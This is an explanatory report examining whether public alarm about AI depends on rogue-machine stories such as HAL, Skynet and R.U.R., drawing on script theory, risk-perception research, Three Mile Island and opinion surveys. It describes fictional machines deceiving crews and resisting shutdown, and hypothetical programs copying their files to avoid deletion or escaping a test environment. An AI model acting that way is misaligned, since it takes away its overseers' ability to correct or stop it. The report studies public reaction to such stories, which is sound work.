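# Does public alarm about AI depend on familiar stories such as HAL and Skynet?

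## The stories of HAL, Skynet and the rogue robot, and what it means to fit them

Some advances in artificial intelligence (AI) frightened people who follow the field only through the news, while others that specialists thought just as large drew admiration or little notice. There was widespread talk of machines escaping human control after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but not after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

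One explanation is that people become alarmed about AI when something a machine does reminds them of a story they already know: HAL, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*; Skynet, the military network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films; or, more loosely, the robot that turns on its makers. Journalists do make the comparison. *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), an item for the American broadcaster NPR, presented the long line of killer-AI films as feeling "more real than ever". But even if the comparison is apt, the resemblance may not be what alarmed people. To find out whether it was, we need to know what the stories contain and what would count as resembling them.

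### Four plots

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a living creature, not a machine. Victor Frankenstein, a young scientist, assembles the creature from parts of bodies and brings it to life, then recoils from it and runs away. Everyone shuns the creature, and it comes to hate its maker and kills Victor's young brother, closest friend and bride. Victor follows it to the Arctic and dies there.

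Many later writers reused the outline of *Frankenstein*. In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops on how the English-speaking West imagines AI. The Royal Society's report on them, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, treats the novel as the model for stories in which unnatural creations rise up against people, and traces its influence through *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator* and the television series *Westworld*. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called this pattern the "Frankenstein complex".

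The Czech writer Karel Čapek moved the revolt into industry in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot". Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh. A factory sells them by the thousand, and governments soon buy them as soldiers. Radius, a robot in charge of the library in the factory's own household, smashes the statues in the drawing room, refuses to work, and asks to go to the stamping mill, where the company destroys faulty robots. He tells the manager's wife, "I don't want a master. I want to be master over others." The robots then issue a manifesto with orders to kill all mankind, save the factories and railways, and return to work. They leave one man alive because he works with his hands as they do.

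Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. In a reply to them, quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he confessed to being "much more interested in men than in Robots". But the robots' revolt is the part of the play that later films kept.

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001* (1968). It wins at chess and chats with the crew in a soft, even voice. When it reports a fault that seems not to exist, the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole during a repair outside the ship and cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation. When Bowman, who is outside in a pod, orders HAL to let him in, it answers, "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Bowman gets in through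 an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's modules. The film leaves HAL's motive open. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL cannot reconcile its duty to report accurately with an order to hide the purpose of the mission.

This was new to cinema. NPR's critic Bob Mondello, in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), recalls that audiences in 1968 were shocked. Until then, film robots had mostly followed someone else's orders, and they were strong rather than clever.

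Skynet is a defence network that a contractor builds for the American military. When it becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Machines then hunt the survivors. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet sends a machine that looks human back in time to murder the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. The American magazine Reason (2024) wrote that, for people who know films well, AI has "long been synonymous with Skynet". In *AI might be watching you*, an Associated Press film guide, Coyle and Bahr (2026) call *The Terminator* perhaps the leading screen portrayal of a world heading towards rule by AI.

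These stories are similar, but they differ in important ways. HAL lives with its crew for months, talks with them, boasts of its reliability, deceives them and kills four of them. Skynet hardly speaks, never appears in the early films, and kills three billion people. The robots of *R.U.R.* are workers in revolt, with a grievance and a manifesto, while Frankenstein's creature pursues a private revenge. HAL and Skynet both turn on people who are about to disconnect them, whereas Radius, one of the robots in *R.U.R.*, asks to be destroyed rather than take another order. A real event may therefore recall one of these stories and have little in common with the others. For example, a chatbot that lies in a friendly voice is closer to HAL, and an autonomous weapon is closer to Skynet.

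### Five elements of the rogue-machine story

The plots share the rogue-machine story, in which a machine with a will of its own disobeys its makers, escapes their control and harms them. The story has five elements, which the following sections use as a working checklist for comparisons. The checklist was drawn up for this report and is not an established scale from film studies or psychology.

1. A single machine that people can name. They can point to one computer, robot or network and hold it responsible.
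2. A will of its own. The machine appears to want something that nobody told it to want.
3. Disobedience or escape. It refuses an order, or leaves the place or the task that its makers set for it.
4. Power over human lives. It controls air, weapons or something else on which people's survival depends.
5. Loss of control. People try to stop it and, at least for a time, they fail.

The second element does not by itself make a machine a villain. National Geographic gives both HAL and Data, the loyal android of *Star Trek*, as examples of fictional AIs that are conscious and self-determined. Machines can also kill without disobeying. Before the revolt in *R.U.R.*, a newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. A massacre by obedient machines belongs to a different story, about the people who give the orders.

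A program can also disobey while remaining under human control. If it refuses an instruction but shuts down when an engineer unplugs it, it shows the third element, disobedience, without the fifth, loss of control. The fifth is probably important to the plot. A researcher at the first of the Royal Society's workshops analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The Royal Society notes that this matched what members of the public had told it in discussions of machine learning, in which computers learn from examples.

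The checklist leaves out a humanlike body because requiring one would exclude the two best-known cases. HAL is a red lens and a voice, and Skynet has no body of its own in the early films. Fictional machines do usually have faces, since filmmakers need actors and people tend to picture any intelligent being as a version of themselves. The drawback of leaving out the body is that a humanoid robot that folds laundry scores low, even if its looks make some people uneasy.

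Fit is the number of these elements that an event or system visibly shows. HAL and Skynet show all five. The revolt in *R.U.R.* shows four, since no single machine leads it, and *Frankenstein* shows four if the creature counts despite being made of flesh. *WarGames* (1983) shows three. Its Pentagon computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it treats a teenager's game as real. People cannot easily stop the computer and millions of lives are at stake, but it has no goals of its own and disobeys nobody.

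Most AI in use fits these stories even less. The Royal Society (2017) contrasted the humanlike machines of the dominant stories with real AI spread across larger systems, such as software that helps doctors detect breast cancer or emergency services respond to floods. Although lives depend on such software, people don't give it a name or see it refuse orders.

How well an event fits these stories should be scored by what the public sees, because the question is about public reaction. If a program breaks out of its test environment, a newspaper reader sees a machine that escaped, even if an engineer knows that it was following a badly written instruction and had no motive of its own. The analyst must also score the event before looking at the reaction. Almost any event can look like *The Terminator* once people are frightened of it, so an analyst who scores fit afterwards will find it wherever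 there was alarm.

### Scripts and capability leaps

Resemblance to a familiar story could affect how people react to an event because a plot they know well becomes a script, a remembered sequence of roles and events that lets them understand a new situation from a few cues. A driver who sees blue lights in the mirror, for example, expects to be pulled over. In the same way, people who read a headline about a computer that ignored a shutdown command may imagine the rest of the plot, including the ending, even though the computer did nothing more.

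Stories about AI vary between cultures. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese stories, which more often show the machine as a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. Western audiences also know friendly machines, from R2-D2 to WALL-E, though most people in Britain and America would name the rogue-machine story first.

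A capability leap is a marked advance in what AI systems can do, as specialists judge it. If public excitement were the measure, every frightening advance would count as large and every quiet one as small, leaving no mismatch between size and alarm to explain. Specialists disagree about particular cases, and some leaps become clear only after a year or two. But specialists judge by things like the difficulty of the problem and the margin over earlier systems, which do not depend on whether the public noticed.

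### What counts as concern

"Alarm" covers reactions of very different strength, which three measures distinguish. Agreement means telling a pollster that AI is dangerous. Priority means ranking AI among one's main worries. Action means doing something about it, such as giving money, joining a protest, changing a vote or refusing to use a product.

Agreement is the easiest to get, because the pollster names the danger in the question and the respondent only has to say yes. *Scary Robots*, a study of the British public, measured this kind of attitude. It covered what people believe AI to be and how far they subscribe to utopian and dystopian stories about it. Getting people to treat AI as a priority is harder, because it then competes with prices, illness and war. Action takes time or money. The same person can agree that AI might end humanity, worry more about paying the rent, and never write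 to a legislator. A story may well raise agreement without changing priority or action, so a result on one measure does not carry over to the others.

Measures of concern also have to include worry about lost jobs, faked pictures or a chatbot's advice to a teenager. If researchers counted only the fear that machines will rise up and kill people, concern would depend on the rogue-machine story by definition, because that fear is the story. Including the other worries makes the claim that concern depends on the story worth testing, because it could then turn out to be false.

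### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

A familiar story could bear on public concern in three ways. It is necessary if concern never rises without it. It is sufficient if concern always rises when it is present. It is a contributing cause if it makes concern more likely, or stronger, than the same event would have produced without it. A fire needs oxygen, whereas dry weather only helps it along. If C stands for a rise in concern above its usual level and F for fit, the three claims are:

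- necessary: P(C | no F) = 0
- sufficient: P(C | F) = 1
- contributing: P(C | F) > P(C | no F), other things being equal

Writers easily mistake the last of these for the first. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* page makes the modest claim that centuries of stories influence what societies find concerning or exciting about new technology. This makes stories a contributing cause, and plenty of concern could still owe nothing to fiction. The claim that alarm depends on the stories is much stronger, because it means that alarm would not arise without them.

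Events and systems can be sorted by whether they involve a capability leap and whether they fit the story. Fit is a matter of degree, but a score of three or more can serve as a rough cutoff. Each of the four combinations can be used to test a different claim.

| Combination | If concern rises | If concern does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Leap and fit | Almost any theory predicts this; the leap and the story are hard to separate | Fit is not sufficient, and neither is a leap |
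| Leap without fit | Fit is not necessary | A leap is not sufficient; fit may be necessary, or few people noticed the advance |
| Fit without leap | Concern does not need a leap; the story may have contributed | Fit is not sufficient |
| Neither | Concern needs neither; something else caused it | Almost any theory predicts this |

The two rows without fit test the claim that alarm requires a familiar story. One well-documented rise in concern in either row would refute the claim. Even many cases without alarm would not prove it, because an advance may cause no alarm simply because nobody outside a laboratory saw it or because it threatened no one. Mondello's piece for Michigan Public lists real troubles that Hollywood never thought to film, including undergraduate writing courses that AI has made unteachable. If people worry a great deal about troubles of that kind, their worry does not depend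 on a familiar story.

To test whether fitting a familiar story contributes to public alarm, researchers need to compare leaps in AI that fit the stories with leaps that don't, and check whether concern rose more after those that fit. But the leaps may also differ in other ways that affect concern. If an AI system escapes its makers and damages a company, it fits the story but also does harm, and the harm alone might explain the reaction. Editors also know the films and may give more coverage to events that recall them. Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by describing the same event to two groups of people, including the story's cues for only one group.

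Someone who believes public alarm depends on these stories could still argue that the films influence people without their noticing. Nearly everyone in Britain or America knows Skynet, so even a person who worries about exam cheating may be unconsciously drawing on it. No survey of those two countries could refute this, because hardly anyone there is unfamiliar with the story and could serve as a comparison. The claim can be tested only among people who grew up with other stories, or who differ in how many of these films they have seen.

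## The view that public concern needs a familiar story

Suppose a laboratory reports that a program copied its own files to another server shortly before engineers were due to delete it. An engineer would see mainly a problem with access permissions. A newspaper reader who knows *The Terminator* would recognise the start of a plot and use it to fill in what the report left out. The reader would assume that the program wants to survive, as machines in films do when they avoid deletion, and would be frightened because in the film plot people try to stop the machine and fail. Someone who had never met the story would know only that a program had copied some files to a server, and would have no reason to be afraid.

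On this argument, people worry about AI only when it fits a familiar story. That would explain why a headline can alarm people with no technical knowledge, and why AlphaFold did not alarm them, since no well-known story involves proteins.

Few writers defend the argument in this form. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) cites several recent studies, including work by Bode and colleagues and Bo and colleagues, for the view that negative and clichéd science fiction strongly and directly affects public opinion of technology. That would make films a contributing cause of concern but not a necessary one. The strong form is worth considering mainly because most of its steps draw on established theories.

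### From a cue to a plot

Script theory came out of attempts in the 1970s to make computers understand stories. Schank's main example of a script in *Using Knowledge to Understand* is a restaurant meal. The script has roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier), a reason for going, and four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and leaving). Each action makes the next possible. If a story says John went into a restaurant, ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless, the reader assumes he also sat down.

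Schank used the term "headers" for words and circumstances that bring a script to mind. "Diner" and "out to eat" are headers for the restaurant script, and hunger can be one too. Context also matters, because a sentence about fuel oil arriving at a restaurant should not bring that script to mind. By analogy, "escaped" and "refused to shut down" could be headers for the rogue-machine story, but a notice that a data centre will shut down for repairs should not evoke it.

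In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested the version of the theory that Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson had set out two years earlier. They asked 161 Stanford students to list what people generally do in one of five routine situations. The lists agreed closely. Of the 730 actions that students gave for eating in a restaurant, only four were mentioned by just one person. In other experiments, people read short stories about such routines and later tended to misremember reading actions that the script implied but the stories had left out. They made this mistake more often after reading several related stories. When a story told events in the wrong order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order.

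This is good evidence that people fill gaps from memory. If they do the same with news about AI, a reader of the report about copied files might later remember a machine that tried to save itself. People have no direct experience of a robot revolt, but Bower and colleagues note that people also learn scripts vicariously, and films are an obvious source.

However, the experiments dealt with attending lectures, buying groceries and visiting the doctor. They show that a script can supply an ending, but not that the ending frightens anyone. Readers also remembered events that blocked a routine's goal better than the routine itself, which suggests another reason why people might remember a disobedient computer. A computer that will not switch off breaks the ordinary script for using one, so it would be memorable even to someone who had never heard of HAL.

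Script theory also explains how people understand events for which they have no script. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used scripts to account for mundane situations and plans to account for novel ones. A plan, in their sense, draws on general knowledge of what people want and how they might get it. Schank gives the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers have no script for this, but they understand it, and it is alarming. A clerk who reads that software now does clerical work at a tenth of the cost can work out the danger to her job in much the same way. The strong view requires this to be impossible, but script theory gives no reason to think it is.

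### Ease of recall and ease of imagining

People may remember a plot and still think it unlikely. To explain why it would frighten them, the argument relies on *Availability* (1973), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether letters such as K and R appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most people chose the start, because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter, but the letters in the test are more common in third place.

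In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to events people must imagine because they have no examples to recall. Someone assessing the risk of an expedition thinks of mishaps it could not cope with. If many come vividly to mind, the expedition seems very dangerous, whether or not they are likely.

People who wonder whether machines could turn on their makers can draw on scenes from films, but they probably have no such scenes for software that treats loan applicants unfairly. If people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, they can be expected to overrate the first and neglect the second. But any vivid material can have this effect, not only fiction. A cousin's redundancy or an unsettling hour with a chatbot may be easier to recall than a film from 1984. People can also picture something in detail without expecting it to happen, so researchers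 need to ask separately what people can picture and what they expect.

### Anchoring and resonance

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici studied how psychoanalysis, then a new and difficult idea, spread through French society in the 1950s. He found that people made sense of it by comparing it to things they knew, such as confession to a priest. Moscovici called this anchoring, which means placing something strange in a category that people already have. (Tversky and Kahneman use the same word for an unrelated effect in estimating numbers.) Anchoring happens between people as much as in individual minds. People repeat a comparison in conversation until it becomes part of what the word means, so someone can think of AI as a rebellious robot without having watched a film about one.

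Moscovici's theory supports the claim that people understand AI through familiar figures, but not the claim that they would otherwise be calm. In his 1984 essay on social representations, he wrote that people find things threatening when they cannot classify or name them, and that anchoring these things in familiar categories makes them less so. If he was right, a machine that resembled nothing familiar might disturb people more than one that resembled HAL.

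The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied public debate rather than individual minds. For *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, they examined decades of American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and identified competing "packages", each with a central frame and its own images and catchphrases. One package presented nuclear power as progress, another as a runaway technology, and another as an industry that escaped public accountability. A package resonates when its ideas match themes already common in the culture, because it then seems natural and familiar.

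Such themes can also reassure people. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom*, an essay that draws on Gamson and Modigliani, describes how talk of the "peaceful atom" calmed fears of the bomb by appealing to a well-established faith in technological progress. AI companies that promise cures and cheap energy can appeal to the same faith.

Gamson and Modigliani thought that a package's success depended not only on its resonance but also on the organisations that promote it and the working habits of journalists. In *The Diffusion of a Debate*, Wetts (2019) studied how American organisations framed climate change, and found that cultural resonance and business power both helped a message win coverage. A message that lacks resonance can therefore still succeed.

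### *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power also provides the best-known case of a film that seemed to come true. *The China Syndrome* is a thriller about a near-meltdown at a fictional Californian power plant and the company's efforts to cover it up. Krämer notes in *The Politics of Independence* that it opened twelve days before a real accident began at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Part of the reactor core melted. By most estimates the damage was relatively minor, but the accident badly frightened the public.

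*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the film *The China Syndrome* had prepared people to be afraid, and that realistic fiction about AI could do the same before an AI accident. Its evidence for the film's influence comes largely from the press and officials. Time magazine wrote that statements by the plant's spokesman sounded as if they came from the film's script, and Newsweek illustrated its coverage with images from the film. An official report called the film's effect on public perception "immeasurable", apparently meaning that it was very large, but the effect may also be impossible to measure.

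The essay also points out that earlier American reactor accidents had attracted far less attention, although some of them killed people and Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time. Gamson and Modigliani discuss one of these, the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, which made little news when most coverage presented nuclear power as progress. This contrast is the best evidence in the nuclear case for the strong view, because people without a suitable story seem to have ignored a similar event. But by 1979 Americans had also become more sceptical of the nuclear industry, and journalists were already paying closer attention to it.

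The polls are consistent with a sharp fright that partly wore off. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty of them. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, shrank again when a presidential commission published its findings in late October, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.

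Some of the shift in opinion came before both the film and the accident. In October 1978, 56 per cent of Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 per cent were in favour, a sharp reversal of earlier results. When another poll repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" also rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

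The China Syndrome probably gave journalists a ready comparison for the accident at Three Mile Island, and some of their readers probably saw the accident through it. But we can't conclude that the public would have stayed calm without the film, because we can't observe the same accident without it. Other things may also have added to the alarm. The operators issued reassurances that they later had to withdraw, and in a week with little other news, the accident took up 40 per cent of evening television news. A survey comparing people who had seen the film before the accident with those who had not would have helped, but a critic in the film journal Jump Cut complained that commentators had largely ignored the film's influence on public attitudes.

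Evidence from other countries does not settle the question. According to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden after Three Mile Island, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Linking this pattern to the film would require knowing how many people in each country had seen it by then, and the countries also differed in many other ways.

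The slowdown in reactor building during the 1980s owed much to economic trends and to regulations older than the film *The China Syndrome*, as *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* acknowledges. The essay also acknowledges that one case can prove little, and gives its sample size as "n = 1". Popular accounts are less cautious. Gizmodo's *1979* told readers that they could thank the film for America's continuing reliance on coal.

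The case is also limited as evidence about AI. The reactor in *The China Syndrome* has no will of its own, and the villains are company managers. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* identifies two dominant frames in the coverage of Three Mile Island, runaway technology and public accountability, and the film's cover-up belongs to the second. Even if public alarm about the accident depended on the film, that would show only that some story was needed, not that it had to be about a rebellious machine. The story was also not yet a familiar one, since the film had been in cinemas for less than two weeks when the accident happened.

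In *Images of nuclear energy*, the historian of physics Spencer Weart makes a broader case that comes close to the strong view. He argues that the frightening images came decades before nuclear devices. In 1901, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. Soddy called this transmutation, and Rutherford told him to avoid the word because people would take them for alchemists. Within a few years, scientists were speculating that a careless experimenter might blow up the world. H. G. Wells wrote of "atomic bombs" in a 1913 novel, and by the 1930s there were dozens of films about death rays. Weart writes that when news of Hiroshima arrived, people understood it "in terms of what they already had in their heads". Radio broadcasters talked of doomsday and Frankenstein even before accurate reports came in.

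Weart's own history also shows that the images had little effect by themselves. In the 1930s, when death rays were common in films, most people associated radioactivity with medicine. Around a hundred patent remedies contained radium, and people took them for complaints from warts to baldness. Large protests began only in the 1950s, after dust from a hydrogen bomb test had killed a Japanese fisherman and fallout had begun to reach people's homes. The protests stopped when the tests moved underground and the fallout ended, although the monster films continued. The timing of the protests therefore followed the fallout, though the images may well have made them angrier.

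In a later article that Physics World quotes, Weart observes that public concern about reactors also declined in the long run after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He attributes this partly to greater caution in the industry, which left opponents with less to fight. He adds that people born after 1986 did not grow up hearing constant anxious talk about nuclear war and radiation, so the fading of the old images may also have contributed.

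### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter, two researchers at Corvinus University of Budapest, have made the closest study of how people use film plots to think about AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected, which helped them tell whether students believed the plots they had in mind.

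Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, though 45 of the 60 said they did not like the genre. *The Terminator* was the first image of a bad future for many students, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest, as script theory would predict. One student's entire answer about the distant bad future was "Like the Matrix!" Only eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of them had referred to it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This student, at least, had absorbed the story without seeing the film, much as Moscovici's theory would suggest.

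More than half of the students said that a good future was harder to talk about than a bad one. Students hoped for better healthcare and less housework, but most soon ran out of detail. The few films that helped them imagine a good future were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and think it leaves people with little idea of what they might want from AI.

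Imagining a disaster did not make most students expect one. They generally thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students who thought something like a film's disaster might happen typically put it 100 to 200 years away. Students thought modest improvements, such as robots that do the dishes, were much more achievable. If people expected whatever they could most easily imagine, the students would have thought disaster more likely than these improvements. A few found the films so relentlessly negative that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

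A defender of the strong view could point out that few students rejected the films altogether. Many thought that milder versions of the problems could be real, and a film might give people that idea without convincing them that a robot war will happen. The interviews are compatible with this, but they cannot show how worried the same students would have been without the films. Testing that would require experiments.

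The later interviews are harder to reconcile with the strong view. In 2021 and 2022 AI was still remote from most students' lives. Several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not consider real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas about its future. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some worried that AI was moving into art, which the earlier group had often assumed it could not make. None of these concerns depends on a machine having a will of its own. But some students thought that a program as fluent as ChatGPT made the old film plots more believable.

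The sample was small, young, educated and from one city, and the change between the two periods was measured by comparing different people. The count of 50 is also partly due to the interview, since asking people to imagine a terrible future with robots almost invites them to think of a film.

### A British survey from before ChatGPT

For *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a much larger sample of 1,078 people online, weighted to represent the British population. The survey dates from 2019 or earlier, when few respondents could have had a long conversation with a machine, and is now mainly of historical interest. It tested eight ideas about AI that Cave and Dihal had drawn from English-language fiction and other imaginative writing. The ideas are four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope of living for ever is paired with the fear of becoming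 more machine than human, and the hope of military dominance with the fear that the weapons will turn on their owners.

Respondents read a one-sentence version of each idea, in random order and without its partner. They said whether they had heard of the idea, then rated how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was on ten-point scales. The table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

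| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
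| Immortality | Let people live for ever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Little-known ideas caused about as much concern as well-known ones, which would be surprising if concern needed a familiar story. Only 20 per cent of people had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but 51 per cent were concerned about it, more than were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people. Across the eight ideas, the correlation between having heard of an idea and being concerned about it is about 0.03, which is close to zero.

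This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The survey covered only eight ideas, half of them hopes, and the published percentages do not show whether the people concerned about an idea were the ones who had heard of it. The wording for obsolescence also mentioned relationships, which makes it hard to separate from alienation. And by asking the question, the researchers gave everyone at least a one-line story to react to. Still, the figures make it difficult to claim that people must have heard a story beforehand to worry about it.

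The British respondents also took machine power more seriously than the Budapest students took their film disasters. Thirty per cent thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. In each age group, between 20 and 23 per cent expected this to affect them in their lifetime. But the sentence they read did not mention a revolt, so some may have pictured Skynet and others a bank's computer whose decisions nobody can challenge.

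Before showing respondents any of these ideas, the researchers asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 156, or 25 per cent, mentioned robots. These answers don't necessarily refer to fiction, since a robot can be a welding arm in a car factory as well as a Terminator. Another 7.7 per cent of answers expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, including six who named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two who named *The Terminator*. That is about one in 44 of the British respondents, who were simply asked what AI is, compared with five out of six students in Budapest who brought up science fiction when interviewers asked them to imagine the future at length.

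## The view that concern comes from harm, dread and distrust

On this view, people worry about AI for the same reasons they would worry about a chemical plant near their home. It might hurt them, they have no say in it, and they do not trust the people who run it. For example, a clerk who learns that software can do her work at a tenth of the cost can worry about it without having seen a film about AI. She has rent to pay, she cannot stop her employer from buying the software, and she may doubt that the company selling it cares what happens to her. Stories may give people words for their worry, but they would worry without the stories too.

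People have often become frightened without a familiar story to prompt them. In 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably passed to humans. Beef sales fell sharply, although no famous film had made people afraid of beef. The view also explains why some advances don't alarm people. AlphaFold injured nobody and raised hopes of new medicines, so most people had no reason to fear it.

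### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to measure what makes a hazard frightening. In one study they asked several groups of Americans, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants also rated each hazard on several scales, including whether those exposed to it choose the risk, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

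Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) set out two main factors behind them:

- **Dread** is high when people feel that they cannot control a hazard, did not choose it, and could die from it in large numbers. It also covers gut fear and a sense that some people bear the risk while others get the benefit.
- **Unknown** is high when a hazard seems new, hard to observe and poorly understood, and when its damage takes a long time to appear.

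Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of almost every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents thought them more voluntary, less catastrophic and much less risky. If frightening images of radiation were enough to alarm people, X-rays should have alarmed them more.

Ratings of dread and deadliness almost perfectly predicted how risky the students and League members thought a hazard was. The close match is not very surprising, because one scale asked directly whether people dreaded the risk or could think about it calmly. The ratings of control and choice are more informative because those scales do not mention fear. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, adds that people fear a risk more when it threatens children or when someone else imposes it. Where state law requires vaccines for children, any risk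 from them meets both conditions, and some parents fear them even though scientists consider them safe.

The table applies Slovic's two factors to three AI systems. The placing is illustrative and rests on judgment, not on survey ratings.

| System | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Low to medium: adults choose to use it and can stop, but parents may not control a child's use | Medium: people use it daily, but its effects on them may take years to show |
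| Protein predictor | Low: it stays in laboratories and may lead to new drugs | High: few people have heard of it or know how it works |
| Hacking agent that picks its own targets | High: victims do not choose the risk and cannot easily stop it, and it could hit many of them at once | High: it is new, and a break-in may go unnoticed for months |

This view and the rogue-machine story both predict that the hacking agent will cause the most alarm and the protein predictor the least. Two of the story's five elements, power over human lives and loss of control, are very close to dread, so alarm about an escaped hacking agent cannot show which explanation is right.

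Cases that fit the familiar story but cause little dread, or cause dread without fitting it, are more useful. A robot vacuum cleaner that rolled out of a hotel and evaded the staff for a day would show four of the five elements, since it is a single machine that seems to want to leave, escapes and resists capture, but most people would laugh. A system that selects military targets and does exactly what its officers ask has power over lives, but it has no will of its own and disobeys nobody. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American adults, 51 per cent opposed the military use of AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. Some of the opponents may have had Skynet in mind, but obedient weapons are frightening even to people who aren't thinking of it.

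With C again standing for a rise in concern and F for fit, and D for the danger that people perceive, the view that only harm matters amounts to:

P(C | F, D) = P(C | no F, D)

On this view, once we know how dangerous people think something is, we learn nothing more about their concern from its likeness to a film. But a story may itself make people think something is more dangerous. Slovic himself thought that a vivid film such as *Jaws* or *The China Syndrome* could seriously distort people's judgments of risk. Researchers would miss this influence if they compared only people who saw the same amount of danger.

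Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied a similar approach to AI, though they did not measure dread or the unknown factor. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Each person saw 15 of 71 scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". With every rating on a scale from −1 to +1, the public's answers roughly followed this formula:

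value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

The formula accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in how people valued AI overall. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk, which would help to explain why few people object to a program that speeds up the search for medicines. Experts saw less risk and gave it less weight (−0.20). However, people made all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who simply dislikes AI may have marked it down on every scale. Compared with experts, members of the public also thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, but the ratings cannot show where they got that idea.

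### Modified crops and the "sci-fi alibi"

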